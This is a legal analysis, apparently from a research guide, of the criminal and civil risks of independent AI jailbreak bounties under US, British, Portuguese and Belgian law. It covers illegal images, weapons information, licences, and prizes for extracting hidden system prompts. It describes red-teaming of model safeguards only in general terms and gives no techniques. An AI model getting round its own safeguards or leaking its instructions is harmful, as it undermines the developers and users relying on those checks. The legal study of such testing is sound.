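The Act does not specify what kind of person or organisation may apply, and the section does not mention the developer's consent, so an independent organiser might qualify. But the minister can attach conditions, charge fees and suspend an authorisation, and the regulations can make it a crime to break the conditions. A minister seems unlikely to authorise whoever signs up for a contest. An organiser with expertise could more plausibly seek authorisation for a few named employees and run the tests itself.

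Even then, the authorisation would remove only part of the legal risk. The defence can apply only to offences listed in the Act, nearly all of which involve obscene, abusive or intimate material. The list does not include computer misuse or breach of contract, so an authorised tester would still have to deal with the developer's terms and any claim of unauthorised access.

### How one image could incriminate everyone who handles it

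Suppose an American bounty pays participants to find failures in an image generator, and one of them tests whether it will produce a sexual image of a child.

The participant may commit a crime just by sending the prompt. Section 1466A also punishes attempts, so someone who was trying to get the image may be guilty even if the model refuses. Online services must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The case against Anderegg began when Meta reported a message on Instagram. In a paper for Lawfare, Pfefferkorn expected platforms to report computer-generated images along with real ones and leave the authorities to work out which are real. The police could therefore start investigating the participant before the organiser has opened the submission.

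If the model complies, the participant has produced the image and probably possesses a copy. Wanting to improve safety is not a defence, although it might persuade a prosecutor not to bring charges. A participant who got the image by accident while testing something else has not knowingly produced it, but could still become guilty of possession by saving it as evidence.

Uploading the image to the contest is distribution. Complete logs and screen recordings help an organiser verify other findings, but here they would increase the legal risk because they would contain the image.

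The organiser then receives and stores the file. A company that does not know what is in a file does not knowingly possess its contents, but a description or filename that states the contents may be enough to give it that knowledge. Once a judge has opened the file, the organiser can no longer claim ignorance. Forwarding it to a second judge, or to the developer as proof, could be a further act of distribution. Running the prompt again to check that it works would produce a new image.

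Federal law separately forbids soliciting these images, and the Supreme Court upheld that offence in *United States v. Williams* (2008). If an organiser's rules invite such images, the published prize would be the main evidence of solicitation.

English law covers most of the same conduct and is stricter about opening files. English courts treat knowingly downloading such an image, or opening it on a computer, as "making" it, which carries up to ten years in prison. A person charged with possession can defend themselves by proving a legitimate reason. In *Atkins v. DPP* (2000), the High Court accepted that genuine academic research could be one, but warned judges to be sceptical. The defence does not apply to making an image, so it would not help a participant who had generated one.

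It is less clear whether the organiser must report the image. The American duty to report falls on providers of electronic communication and remote computing services, so it probably does not apply to a small charity that reads entries in its own inbox. It might apply to an organiser that runs a portal where participants store files and message each other. A provider that deliberately fails to report faces a large fine, so a lawyer should settle whether the duty applies before the portal opens. The organiser can report voluntarily either way, and any promise to keep participants' names confidential needs an exception for these reports.

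### Submissions that nobody asked for

Every bounty should exclude this category in its rules. The exclusion shows that the organiser did not solicit the images, and it lets participants know that they cannot win anything by making them. The organiser may still receive some. A participant testing a filter for violence may upload 500 pictures without noticing that one of them is illegal, or someone who dislikes the organiser may send illegal images on purpose.

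American law gives an innocent recipient a narrow defence to a charge of possession. The recipient must have had fewer than three images and must have promptly and in good faith either destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement and given officers access. The recipient must not have let anyone else see them, so an organiser that routinely has two people review each entry, as Mozilla does at 0DIN, could lose this defence by following its normal procedure.

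In England, people who receive an image without asking for it have a defence if they do not keep it for an unreasonable time. The 2026 Act will add a similar defence to a new offence, possessing a "CSA image-generator", which had not come into force by late August. The definition includes "information in electronic form" made to create these images or make them easier to create. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who adapt models for abuse, but read literally it could also cover a saved jailbreak written to produce such images. An organiser that asked participants to send only the prompt might therefore still receive something illegal to keep. If an organisation commits the offence, directors who agreed to it or knowingly let it happen are guilty too.

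The organiser can still prevent much of this by blocking attachments on its form and asking for a short description first, so that staff can reject a forbidden entry before receiving it. Text is safer than images but not always legal. In *United States v. Whorley* (2008), the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states upheld convictions, including for sending obscene emails that contained no pictures.

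If an illegal output gets through, staff should stop looking, lock the file without copying it, and immediately contact one named person who knows whom to report it to. The organiser's lawyer should approve these steps in advance, because whether to delete the file or preserve it for the police depends on the country and the facts. The developer can usually find the output from the account and the time of the request, so the organiser doesn't need to send the picture.

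The exclusion should also cover sexual images of real adults made without their consent. Mai and colleagues explain that the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 criminalises distributing these images but not creating or possessing them. State laws vary. In England and Wales, it is a crime to create such an image or to ask someone else to create one. An organiser there that offered a prize for getting a model to produce a nude image of a celebrity could commit an offence just by making the offer.

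### Dangerous weapons information

In the United States, a model's explanation of how to build a weapon is usually not illegal in itself. A lawyer would look at what the participant and organiser did with it, and why.

The main assistance offence is teaching or distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while intending it to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends to use it that way. A participant who sends a dangerous answer to a judge to show that a safeguard failed has no such intent. Someone who posts it in a forum where people are discussing an attack would find it much harder to deny that intent. The lawyer would also check the laws on biological and chemical weapons and on material support for terrorism. Nuclear weapon designs need special care, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about them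 even if the government did not produce it.

Innocent intent offers less protection under export control law. These rules restrict sending certain technical information abroad, and showing it to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, but the government can impose civil penalties for accidental ones. Information that is already public is generally exempt, but a confidential bounty submission is not public. An international contest may have a participant in one country, a judge in another and a server in a third, so submissions may cross borders. The Fable 5 shutdown in June 2026 showed that the US government may impose export controls on a model after learning of a way past its safeguards.

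In the UK, section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, even without any terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defence, and academic research can qualify under the Act. An organiser would want legal advice on whether a prize contest counts as academic research before collecting working recipes.

An organiser rarely needs the full recipe. It can ask for redacted evidence that the safeguard failed, like the evidence Barton-Cooper gave SpaceXAI, and have a qualified expert judge whether the redacted parts would matter. If the expert has to see those parts, the organiser should find out the expert's nationality and which country they are in before sending anything.

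## Computer misuse law in Britain, Portugal and Belgium

An online bounty can fall under the criminal law of several countries at once. If someone in Lisbon enters a Canadian contest and attacks a model on a server in Ireland, Portugal can claim jurisdiction because the participant typed the prompts there, and Ireland can because the server is there. Canada may also investigate whoever offered the money.

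These countries' laws have a common model, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime of 2001. Its members, which include the United States, agree to make it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without right" or to help someone else do so. But each member decides what gives a person that right, and whether to excuse researchers who don't have it.

National rules on jurisdiction are broad. British courts can hear a case of unauthorised access if either the accused or the target computer was in the UK. Portugal's Cybercrime Law covers acts physically committed in Portugal, even against computers abroad, and attacks from abroad on computers in Portugal. It also covers offences that benefit an organisation based there, so a Lisbon non-profit that runs a bounty could bring its foreign participants under Portuguese law.

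A participant usually can't find out which data centre answered a prompt, but an organiser can ask participants where they live. Their country of residence is the one most likely to prosecute them, since extradition for a minor offence is unlikely and courts can refuse it even for serious ones. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to extradite Lauri Love to the United States on charges of hacking US government computers from England. The court relied partly on his health and partly on the case for trying him in England.

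### Britain

The UK Parliament passed the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* to secure computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Under section 1, a prosecutor must prove that a person made a computer do something to get access to a program or data, that the access was unauthorised, and that the person knew this. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any loss, or even that the person gained access. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

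Unlike the CFAA, the Act gives a developer no civil claim. A developer could complain to the police or, in England, bring a private prosecution.

Access is unauthorised if the person has no right to control that kind of access and no consent from anyone who does. A participant would argue that the developer agreed to let them run the model, and that a jailbreak runs it like any other prompt. The developer would reply that its terms limit that consent. No reported British case appears to settle this for jailbreaks, but two older rulings give the developer some support.

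In a 1999 extradition case, *Allison*, an American Express employee had opened customer accounts that she had no authority to see. The House of Lords held that permission to view some data does not extend to similar data. This ruling poses a greater risk to a participant who reads another customer's session than to one who gets a new answer from the model. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail server consents to ordinary emails but not to emails sent to disrupt the server. English judges may therefore consider a person's purpose when deciding what the owner agreed to, which the US Supreme Court declined to do in *Van Buren*.

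*Lennon* concerned section 3, which covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer or program, or is reckless about whether the act will do so. The offence carries up to ten years in prison. A jailbreak normally leaves the developer's safety filter running, though the developer might still argue that it impairs the filter. Section 3 is a more realistic danger for someone whose script overloads the service.

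Section 3A makes it an offence to supply an "article" intending someone to use it for unauthorised access, or believing that someone is likely to. Obtaining one in order to pass it on for that use is also an offence. Articles include electronic data, so a saved jailbreak could be one, but only if using it would break section 1 or section 3. If it would, an organiser that sells working prompts to subscribers, as Mozilla does, faces more legal risk than one that only reads them.

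#### Offering the prize

An organiser who never uses the model would still have to consider the Serious Crime Act 2007. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it is an offence under the Act to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime if the person intends to encourage it, or believes that someone will commit it and that their own action will help. The maximum sentence is normally the same as for the crime itself.

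An organiser can be guilty of encouraging a crime even if nobody commits it, so one that advertised $5,000 for other customers' conversations could be guilty before anyone entered. The organiser doesn't have to be in Britain, as long as it knows or believes that the crime might take place at least partly in England or Wales. A foreign organiser that accepts entries from London would have trouble denying that it believed this.

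The 2007 Act contains a defence of acting reasonably, which the organiser has to prove. The court considers how serious the expected crime was, and the purpose and authority the organiser claims to have had. An organiser that banned access to other people's data, paid modest prizes and told the developer about every flaw could make a fair case that it acted reasonably. The participant has no equivalent defence under the Computer Misuse Act, so a court could convict the participant who ran a test even if it acquitted the organiser who paid for it.

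#### The missing public-interest defence

In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, under section 1. After donating to a tsunami appeal online, he had suspected that the site was fake and changed the web address to see whether he could reach files outside the public area. The judge expressed regret but fined him £400. Hackread's *New Portuguese Law Shields Ethical Hackers from Prosecution* reports that Cuthbert, who now co-chairs the British government's cyber security advisory board, was the first to publicise Portugal's exemption.

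The law he broke still has no exception for good motives. The security company NCC Group complains in *Now is the time to CyberUp* that the Act does not distinguish attackers from professionals acting in the public interest. Prosecutors can decide that a case isn't worth bringing, but a participant can't require them to drop it.

UK security minister Dan Jarvis said on 3 December 2025 that the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. In February 2026 he said the review was continuing, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Cybersecurity* (2026). TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026) records an opposition proposal to make the government review the need for a defence within a year of a cyber security bill becoming law.

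In May the government put the reform into its planned National Security Bill. Campaigners called this "a genuine turning point", but Jen Ellis, an adviser to the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. The government repeated its promise in a cyber action plan on 9 December. According to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026), the government had not yet published the bill, and its plan did not say who would qualify.

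The version reported in May would give an AI bounty almost no protection. It would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and typing a jailbreak into a chatbot is not scanning. Researchers would have to stop when they found a flaw. They would also have to be British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council, and few people who enter a public contest are likely to have that accreditation.

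### Portugal

Article 8-A of Portugal's Cybercrime Law already excuses researchers from the offences of illegitimate access and illegitimate interception. The government added the article through Decree-Law 125/2025, which it published on 4 December 2025 and which took effect on 3 April 2026, according to Garrigues' *New legal framework for cybersecurity*.

In September 2026 the cybercrime office of Portugal's Prosecutor General advised prosecutors on how to read the article. As Pinto (2026), in *Portugal clarifica quando os hackers não cometem crime*, reports, a researcher has to meet every condition, and calling oneself an ethical hacker is not enough:

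1. The researcher's only intention must be to identify vulnerabilities and improve cybersecurity by disclosing them. The researcher must not have created the vulnerabilities.
2. The researcher must not be seeking an economic advantage or the promise of one. Hackread explains that normal professional pay is allowed.
3. The researcher must immediately tell the system's owner or manager and the national cybersecurity centre, the CNCS. If personal data is involved, Pinto says the researcher must also tell the person it belongs to, while Hackread says the data protection regulator.
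4. The testing must be proportionate and go no further than identifying the flaw requires. The article rules out denial-of-service attacks, phishing, social engineering, password theft and malware. Deleting data or copying it without permission is also ruled out, as is harming the owner or anyone else.
5. The researcher must not violate personal data that the law protects.
6. The researcher must keep the finding confidential while the owner has a chance to fix it, and delete any data collected within ten days of the fix.

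The ban on social engineering could confuse AI testers, because many jailbreaks involve lying to the model, for instance by claiming to be a doctor. A court would probably read the term in its usual sense of deceiving people, though the list's drafters do not seem to have had chatbots in mind.

#### Whether a participant may seek a prize

The second condition almost certainly excludes an ordinary participant in an independent bounty. A cash prize is an economic advantage, and even the promise of one is enough, so a participant who enters to win fails the condition even if they receive nothing. The prosecutors' note specifically excludes from the exemption bounty hunters who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's knowledge in order to obtain rewards.

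The note is guidance for prosecutors, and a Portuguese court could disagree with it. But it follows the wording of the condition so closely that a participant would be unwise to count on a court disagreeing.

An organiser could try to use the exception for professional pay. A university researcher on a fixed salary who tests a model as part of their job could reasonably claim it, but a freelancer who gets $1,000 for each jailbreak could not, whatever the contract calls the payment. The organiser could also offer people living in Portugal public credit instead of a prize, if they are willing to take part on those terms.

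Someone who found a flaw out of curiosity before hearing of the bounty may not have been seeking money when they ran the test. They would still need to have reported the flaw immediately, and repeating the attack for the organiser would be a new act done to win a prize.

#### What the participant risks without the exemption

A Council of Europe table prints an older version of the Portuguese access offence. That version sets a maximum of three years in prison if the offender got in by breaking security rules. The range is one to five years if the offender learned a trade secret or legally protected confidential data, or made a considerable profit. Prosecutors need a complaint to pursue the less serious forms, but not the form that carries one to five years. Under that version, a developer that wanted to avoid publicity could keep an ordinary jailbreak out of court by not complaining, but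 could not stop a case about stolen weights that way.

Testing that the system's owner has authorised is in principle not an offence. Pinto notes that a hired tester must still report vulnerabilities to the CNCS, so even a bounty with the developer's consent would need a rule about reporting for testers in Portugal.

### Belgium

Belgium's framework has been in force since 15 February 2023, according to an official statement on News.belgium. DLA Piper's *Ethical hacking is now allowed under Belgian law* (2023) explains that the framework protects any person or organisation that looks for vulnerabilities and reports them under set conditions, even if they belong to the organisation they are testing. The rules are now in articles 22 and 23 of a law of 26 April 2024.

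Valéry Vander Geeten, legal officer at the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB), called Belgium's policy the most comprehensive of its kind in the EU. He told The Daily Swig, in *New legal protections for security researchers could be the strongest*, that the Netherlands had only a statement that prosecutors would not pursue ethical hackers, and that Lithuania's protection was limited to critical infrastructure. He works for the agency that receives researchers' reports, but Belgium's published procedure does go further than the Dutch statement or the Lithuanian protection.

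A researcher must meet two deadlines to keep the protection. Within 24 hours of discovering a potential vulnerability, the researcher must send the responsible organisation and the CCB a short notice that identifies the system and describes the flaw in simple terms. A full notice with the steps to reproduce the flaw must follow within 72 hours of the discovery. Both periods start when the researcher should reasonably have known about the flaw, after a reasonable time to check it.

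The researcher may do only what is necessary and proportionate to show that the flaw exists, so if a small demonstration is enough, they must stop there. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium lists malware, phishing and brute-force password attacks as examples of what may go too far. Researchers need a written agreement before testing some bodies, such as the police and the defence ministry.

Publishing identifying details requires permission from the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB). If the CCB has not answered a formal request after 90 days, the researcher may assume that it doesn't object. This is better than the open-ended wait in Anthropic's disclosure policy.

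A researcher who meets the conditions can have a defence to several crimes, including unauthorised access, copying data and possessing hacking tools. The protection can also cover civil liability and breach of a contractual duty of confidentiality. The CCB reviews whether the researcher kept to the rules, but only the judicial authorities can decide.

#### Rewards and third parties

Belgium's rule on payment is looser than Portugal's, but it's unclear whether it helps an independent bounty. *Cybersecurity 2025* (De Smedt, de France and colleagues, 2025) states that researchers cannot request payment unless they have agreed it in advance, as in a bug bounty. The CCB similarly forbids selling a finding to the organisation or a third party unless a reward was explicitly agreed beforehand. An independent organiser publishes its prizes before testing starts, so a participant could argue that the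 exception applies.

The CCB then says that a researcher may not use the vulnerability for their own benefit or anyone else's "without the contractual agreement of the responsible organisation". Winning a prize with it looks like a personal benefit, which is a problem for a bounty run without the developer's consent. The CCB probably had in mind bounties that the tested organisation has agreed to, but it doesn't say so, and an organiser could ask it.

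Submitting the finding to the organiser is also difficult, because the researcher may share identifying details with third parties "not involved in the research" only if the CCB agrees. An organiser that helps to design or reproduce the tests could argue that it is involved. It could also put its name on the notice, since the CCB accepts joint notices if the signatories take collective responsibility. An organiser that only judges entries would have a weaker argument.

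0DIN's procedure would not work in Belgium, because both deadlines could pass during its two-week confidentiality period. An organiser that accepts participants from Belgium should let them notify the developer and the CCB at once.

#### Where the computer is

The Belgian framework applies to products and systems located in Belgium, wherever the company that owns them is based. The CCB warns that a researcher who tests systems partly or wholly abroad is protected only in Belgium. Google has a large data centre in Saint-Ghislain, so some prompts to its models might be processed in Belgium, but a participant would have no practical way to check. Running a downloadable model at home avoids this problem.

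### The same test in all three countries

Suppose a resident of each country pays for an ordinary account to use a closed model, jailbreaks it by hand, and tells the developer the same day. They also send the result to a foreign organiser for a $1,000 prize. The servers are abroad, and no court has ruled on facts like these.

| Country | Main uncertainty about the offence | Can the participant use a research exemption? | Is the organiser protected? |
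| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | Whether the developer's consent covers forbidden prompts | No, none is in force | Only by proving that it acted reasonably |
| Portugal | Whether a paying user who breaks the terms is still authorised | No, because of the prize | Probably not |
| Belgium | Whether seeking the prize is fraudulent intent | Doubtful, because of the prize and the servers' location | Perhaps, if it took part in the research |

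In Britain, liability depends on consent. If paying for the account gave the participant permission to send any prompt, there is no crime and the missing defence doesn't matter. Otherwise, it matters whether the participant knew they lacked permission, and someone who has read a policy against jailbreaking will find it hard to say they thought the developer agreed.

The Portuguese offence also depends on whether the owner authorised the access. A prosecutor could also argue that a safety filter is a security rule, so defeating it brings the higher penalty. The participant would answer that the filter controls what the model writes, not who may enter the system.

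Belgian law is more lenient toward someone with a valid account. It distinguishes outsiders who break in from users who exceed their permission, and such users commit an offence only if they have fraudulent intent or intend to cause harm. Fraudulent intent generally means seeking an unlawful benefit. A prosecutor might argue that a prize for breaking the developer's terms is an unlawful benefit, while the participant would argue that entering a public contest is lawful. If the participant is right, they may not need the exemption.

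#### Harmful answers and security flaws

The Portuguese and Belgian exemptions cover vulnerabilities but do not mention harmful model behaviour. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium (CCB) uses the EU definition of a vulnerability, a weakness in a product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat broadly enough to include events that could harm a system's users or other people. A jailbreak that gets a model to write working malware fits the definition of a vulnerability fairly well, because an attacker could exploit the weakness to hurt someone.

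Biased advice and cheating agents don't fit the definition well, as is also the case under the US Justice Department's policy on security research. A participant who defeats a safeguard to find such faults might therefore commit the offence without being protected by the rule that excuses it. Portugal's article is from the decree-law that implements the same EU directive, so a Portuguese court would probably start from a similar definition.

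In Britain, the proposal reported in May would not cover model behaviour at all.

#### The foreign organiser

Portuguese criminal law punishes a person who deliberately gets someone else to commit a crime as if they had committed it themselves, provided that the other person at least begins the crime. The research exemption describes the tester's conduct. An organiser could argue that it shares the tester's exemption, but the prize it offers will normally have disqualified the tester.

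Belgium's exemption is open to organisations as well as individuals, which makes it the most promising of the three for an organiser that runs tests itself. An organiser that only pays is in a worse position, because Belgium has a separate offence of ordering or inciting someone to hack, with a maximum of five years in prison. The CCB's list of actions that can be proportionate includes unauthorised access and possessing hacking tools but not incitement, though the list is not exhaustive, so incitement might still qualify. Belgium has been replacing its Criminal Code, so a Belgian lawyer would need to check which version applies on the date of the test.

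An organiser with no staff or assets in these countries may never be prosecuted there, but participants who live there are within reach of the police. An organiser that opens a contest worldwide should at least find out whether entering it could be a crime in the countries where it advertises.

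## One bounty run three ways, and what lawyers must settle

Suppose a charity in California offers $100,000 in prizes for evidence that AI models will behave dangerously. It accepts 200 participants from ten countries, including Britain, Portugal and Belgium, and lets them use jailbreaks. It bans sexual images of children and tells participants to redact weapons instructions. No court appears to have ruled on a contest like this. The charity's legal position depends heavily on where participants test the models.

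In the download version, participants download models' weights and run the models on their own machines. In the accounts version, they attack closed models through accounts they opened themselves. In the website version, they type prompts into the charity's site, and the charity's server sends the prompts to a developer through one API account.

| Claim | Download version: who is at risk | Accounts version: who is at risk | Website version: who is at risk | How settled is the law? |
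| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | Participants, if the licence bans jailbreaks | Participants, and the charity if it checks entries on its own account | Charity | Courts enforce such terms, but losses are hard to prove |
| Inducing a breach | Charity, if the licence bans jailbreaks | Charity | Nobody, unless participants also use their own accounts | California's tests are clear but untried on a bounty |
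| Unauthorised access | Almost nobody | Participants, and the charity if it encouraged a crime | Charity, perhaps with participants | No known US ruling on jailbreaks, and other countries differ |
| Breaking digital locks | Almost nobody | Participants, slightly | Charity, slightly | The Copyright Office's view is favourable but doesn't bind courts |
| Taking trade secrets | Almost nobody | Participants and charity, if they seek hidden instructions | Participants and charity, if they seek hidden instructions | Unsettled for prompt attacks |
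| Illegal images | Whoever makes, sends or keeps them | Whoever makes, sends or keeps them | Charity and participants | Mostly settled, and the developer's consent is no defence |

In the accounts version, the charity's main worry is a claim for inducing breach of contract. *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, in which the judge dismissed similar claims against a critic, would help the charity somewhat, especially if the charity published its findings for free. Participants face more risks. They can lose their accounts, and Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for attempts to get around its safeguards, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Participants in Britain have no public-interest defence to a computer misuse charge, and the prize disqualifies those in Portugal from the research exemption.

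The website version moves most of the contract risk to the charity, which could break the developer's terms hundreds of times in a week. One suspended account would end the contest for everybody. *Amazon v. Perplexity* would not help the charity much, because the court relied on evidence that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. In return, the charity can block requests for images, keep reliable logs, and switch off all the testing within a minute.

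A charity that wanted only to protect itself would therefore choose the accounts version over the website version, but that choice would pass the risk to its 200 participants. The download version is the safest for everyone if the charity picks the right model, although its findings may not apply to the closed models most people use.

### Licence conditions on downloadable models

A participant who downloads a model doesn't use the developer's servers but must still follow the model's licence, and licences vary a lot. Google released the Gemma 4 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what people use the software for, and its conditions mostly concern copies they pass on. Someone who jailbreaks Gemma 4 at home therefore doesn't breach an agreement with Google, so the charity hasn't induced a breach.

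For earlier Gemma models, however, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* bans attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters", and the *Gemma Terms of Use* add that users must not "encourage or permit anyone else to violate" the terms. If the charity ran an older Gemma model to check entries, it would accept those terms. Google could then sue the charity directly for offering the prize, without having to prove that it induced someone else's breach.

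Meta's terms are at least as strict. Under the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to circumvent safety measures or "facilitate any action" to do so. They also agree not to let others use the model for forbidden purposes, which include developing weapons. The *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) makes this policy part of the licence. If a user breaks it, Meta can end the licence, and the user must delete the model. A user who kept running it might also face a copyright claim, if copyright protects model weights at all.

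Every Llama 4 user also promises to cover claims that other people bring against Meta because of how that user ran the model. A participant whose test agent sends abusive emails to strangers could owe Meta money under this promise even though Meta never saw the test.

Meta also gives people who live in the European Union no right to run any Llama 4 model that handles images as well as text, so the participants in Portugal and Belgium would have to use something else. The restriction doesn't apply to end users of a product that contains such a model, so they could perhaps test it on a website the charity hosted. But the charity would then be letting others use Llama for forbidden purposes.

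The charity needs to read the licence for each version it lists. The licence for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, requires large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with the model's developer if their revenue reaches $20 million over a year (quoted in Willison, 2026). This charity won't reach that threshold, but a commercial platform that hosted the contest might.

Participants also have to run the model themselves. Infosecurity Magazine reported that gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, works on most computers with 16GB of memory, while the larger one needs 80GB. A participant with an old laptop may be tempted to use a hosted copy instead. Someone who appeared to speak for Google said in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that people who use Gemma 4 through Google's API are subject to the API's terms and Google's prohibited use policy.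 A participant who did this would move into the accounts version of the bounty, probably without noticing. The contest rules should name the permitted models and require participants to run them on their own hardware.

### How changed facts change the answer

#### A letter telling the charity to stop

Two weeks into the contest, the developer's lawyers write to the charity and demand that it stop. In the website version, the charity should switch off the page at once, because the court in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* held a company liable for continuing after a similar letter. In the accounts version, the letter doesn't end the participants' own permission, but the charity can no longer say it didn't know the developer objected. It should pause the contest and tell participants why. In the download version with Gemma 4, the letter changes very little, because the Apache 2.0 license is irrevocable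 for people who follow its conditions.

Park and Albert (2024) point out in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* that such a letter is not a court order and that the recipient generally doesn't have to answer it. Senders usually extend a deadline for someone looking for a lawyer. A letter from an outside litigation firm deserves more attention than one signed "legal team". If the letter mentions authorisation or the CFAA, the charity should get legal advice before anyone runs another test.

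#### A prize for hidden instructions

The charity now adds a $10,000 bonus for a closed model's system prompt. In the accounts and website versions, the charity could then face a trade-secret claim for its own conduct, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act covers people who knowingly acquire a secret that someone obtained improperly. The bonus also weakens the charity's defence under Section 1201, because one federal agency thought that extracting a hidden prompt could count as breaking a digital lock. The download version usually has no such secret to take, because the person running the model writes the system prompt. The charity could avoid most of these problems by paying for proof that a leak is possible and refusing to accept the prompt's text.

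#### A participant under 18

One winner turns out to be 16. In most American states a minor can cancel a contract, so the winner might be able to cancel both the developer's terms and the release in the charity's rules. That would protect the winner from some civil claims and leave the charity with less protection than it expected. The winner could still be criminally liable, because a 16-year-old can commit a computer offence. The winner may also have had no right to use the model, because Google requires users of older Gemma models to be old enough to make a contract.

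The charity should admit only adults and check ages before testing starts, because a check at payment comes too late. Some contests do admit minors, such as the Presidential AI Challenge, a US government contest for students whose *Official Rules and Permission Forms* include a section on consent from parents and guardians. But the students in that contest build AI projects, while this charity wants people to obtain dangerous outputs.

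#### Publication before notice

Suppose a participant posts a working jailbreak online before reporting it to anyone. In the accounts version, the participant would probably lose any safe harbour the developer offers, and a participant in Belgium would risk losing the research exemption there. The developer could also prove damage more easily, because strangers could now use the jailbreak. In the download version, there may be no contract to break, but the developer can't repair copies already downloaded. Early notice would still let it warn the companies that host the model and fix the next release.

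The charity could face a defamation claim if it repeated the finding and got a fact wrong. It should reproduce the result before naming the developer in public.

### Why a general guide can't settle these points

Nearly every answer above depends on which court hears the case. Park and Albert note that American courts can read the same federal statute differently until the Supreme Court decides the question, and their guide doesn't cover other countries' laws or differences between states. The leading rulings are also narrow. The judges in *Amazon v. Perplexity* ruled only on the evidence about one shopping agent, and *Van Buren* left open whether contractual limits on access count under the CFAA.

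The contracts change even faster than the law. Google switched from its own Gemma terms to Apache 2.0 in a single release, and Anthropic's current usage policy is less than a month old. A legal opinion written in the spring may be based on terms that have since been replaced.

The charity also needs more than one kind of lawyer. A civil litigator might advise it to answer a developer's letter fully and politely, while a criminal defence lawyer might tell it to say nothing, because a prosecutor could use the answer.

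*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) provides the best evidence on how legal risk affects researchers. It draws on interviews with 36 researchers in Britain and the United States who had run into legal risk, and with eight professionals who had supported thousands of others. A summary of the results, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), reports that the researchers mentioned contract law far more often than hacking law. They lost time and money to threats with a doubtful legal basis, even when no lawsuit followed. Park and Thomas chose people who had experienced these risks, so the study can't show how often a typical tester meets them.

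One lawyer told the interviewers that appearing on a client's behalf was often enough to make a company drop its threat. If that is typical, the charity may get more from having a lawyer ready to reply than from a long legal opinion on whether it would win.

### What legal privilege adds

The charity needs to discuss some facts that would hurt it in court. If its director emails the board that most winning entries will break the developer's terms, the developer could use the email to show that the charity intended the breach. If the director instead writes this in confidence to the charity's lawyer to get legal advice, attorney-client privilege will normally let the charity refuse to hand over the message.

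Privilege protects the charity's conversations with its lawyer but not the underlying facts, so the developer can still ask the director under oath what the charity paid for. Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged, and privilege doesn't cover a request for help in committing a crime. The charity can also lose privilege by forwarding the lawyer's advice to a donor. If staff receive an illegal image, they should describe it to the lawyer rather than attach it, since sending it could be a crime.

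Privilege can begin at different times. EFF treats messages from people seeking a lawyer as privileged even if it turns down the case. But the Cyberlaw Clinic warns on its web page for *A Researcher’s Guide to Legal Risks of Security Research* that nothing people send the clinic is confidential until they become clients. A first message to a lawyer should therefore name the parties and the subject but leave out the damaging details.

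Park and Albert warn that emails to people at American public universities can become public through open records requests. If one of the contest's judges works at a state university, the charity should leave that judge off emails about legal matters.

The charity's lawyer also doesn't represent the participants. Researchers told Pisaniello and colleagues that university lawyers likewise work for the university, not its staff. The contest rules should state this so that participants don't confess to the charity's lawyer believing that the conversation is privileged and the lawyer is on their side.

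### Questions for each kind of lawyer

The charity should bring its draft rules, its list of models and a diagram showing whose computer sends each prompt. It could then put these questions to each specialist:

- Technology litigator: Which contracts will the charity and the participants have accepted by launch day? Where could a developer sue, and does that place have an anti-SLAPP law the charity could use? Does jailbreaking through a valid account count as unauthorised access there?
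- Criminal defence lawyer: Could any of the prizes count as encouraging a crime or conspiring to commit one? What should staff do in the first hour after an illegal file arrives, and who talks to the police?
- Intellectual property lawyer: Which prize categories could bring in a trade secret? May the charity publish the winning prompts?
- Export control lawyer: May judges in other countries read the submissions, and does the answer change if the entries are confidential?
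- Privacy lawyer: What personal data will the logs contain, how long may the charity keep it, and may it move European participants' data to the United States?
- A local lawyer in each country where participants live: Is it a crime there to enter the contest, or to offer the prize? Does the money cost participants a research exemption?

Ten local opinions could cost more than the prizes. The charity can reduce the bill by admitting participants from only three or four countries in the first year, or by limiting participants from the other countries to the download version.

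### Prizes, tax, insurance and trustees

**Contest rules.** Mon explains in *Running a Sweepstakes or Contest in the US* that a promotion combining a prize, chance and payment to enter is usually an illegal lottery in the United States. Having judges score entries on published criteria removes chance. A random draw to break ties would reintroduce chance, and a participant's paid subscription to the model might then look like payment to enter.

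New York and Florida require promoters of sweepstakes worth more than $5,000 to register and to guarantee the full value of the prizes, according to Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026). Sweeppea, a company that sells sweepstakes services, says in its guide *Which States Require Sweepstakes Registration and Bonding?* that judged contests don't need to register in either state. Arizona requires registration for some games of skill, and its rules can depend on whether entrants have to buy something. A lawyer should check whether a $20 monthly model subscription counts as a purchase.

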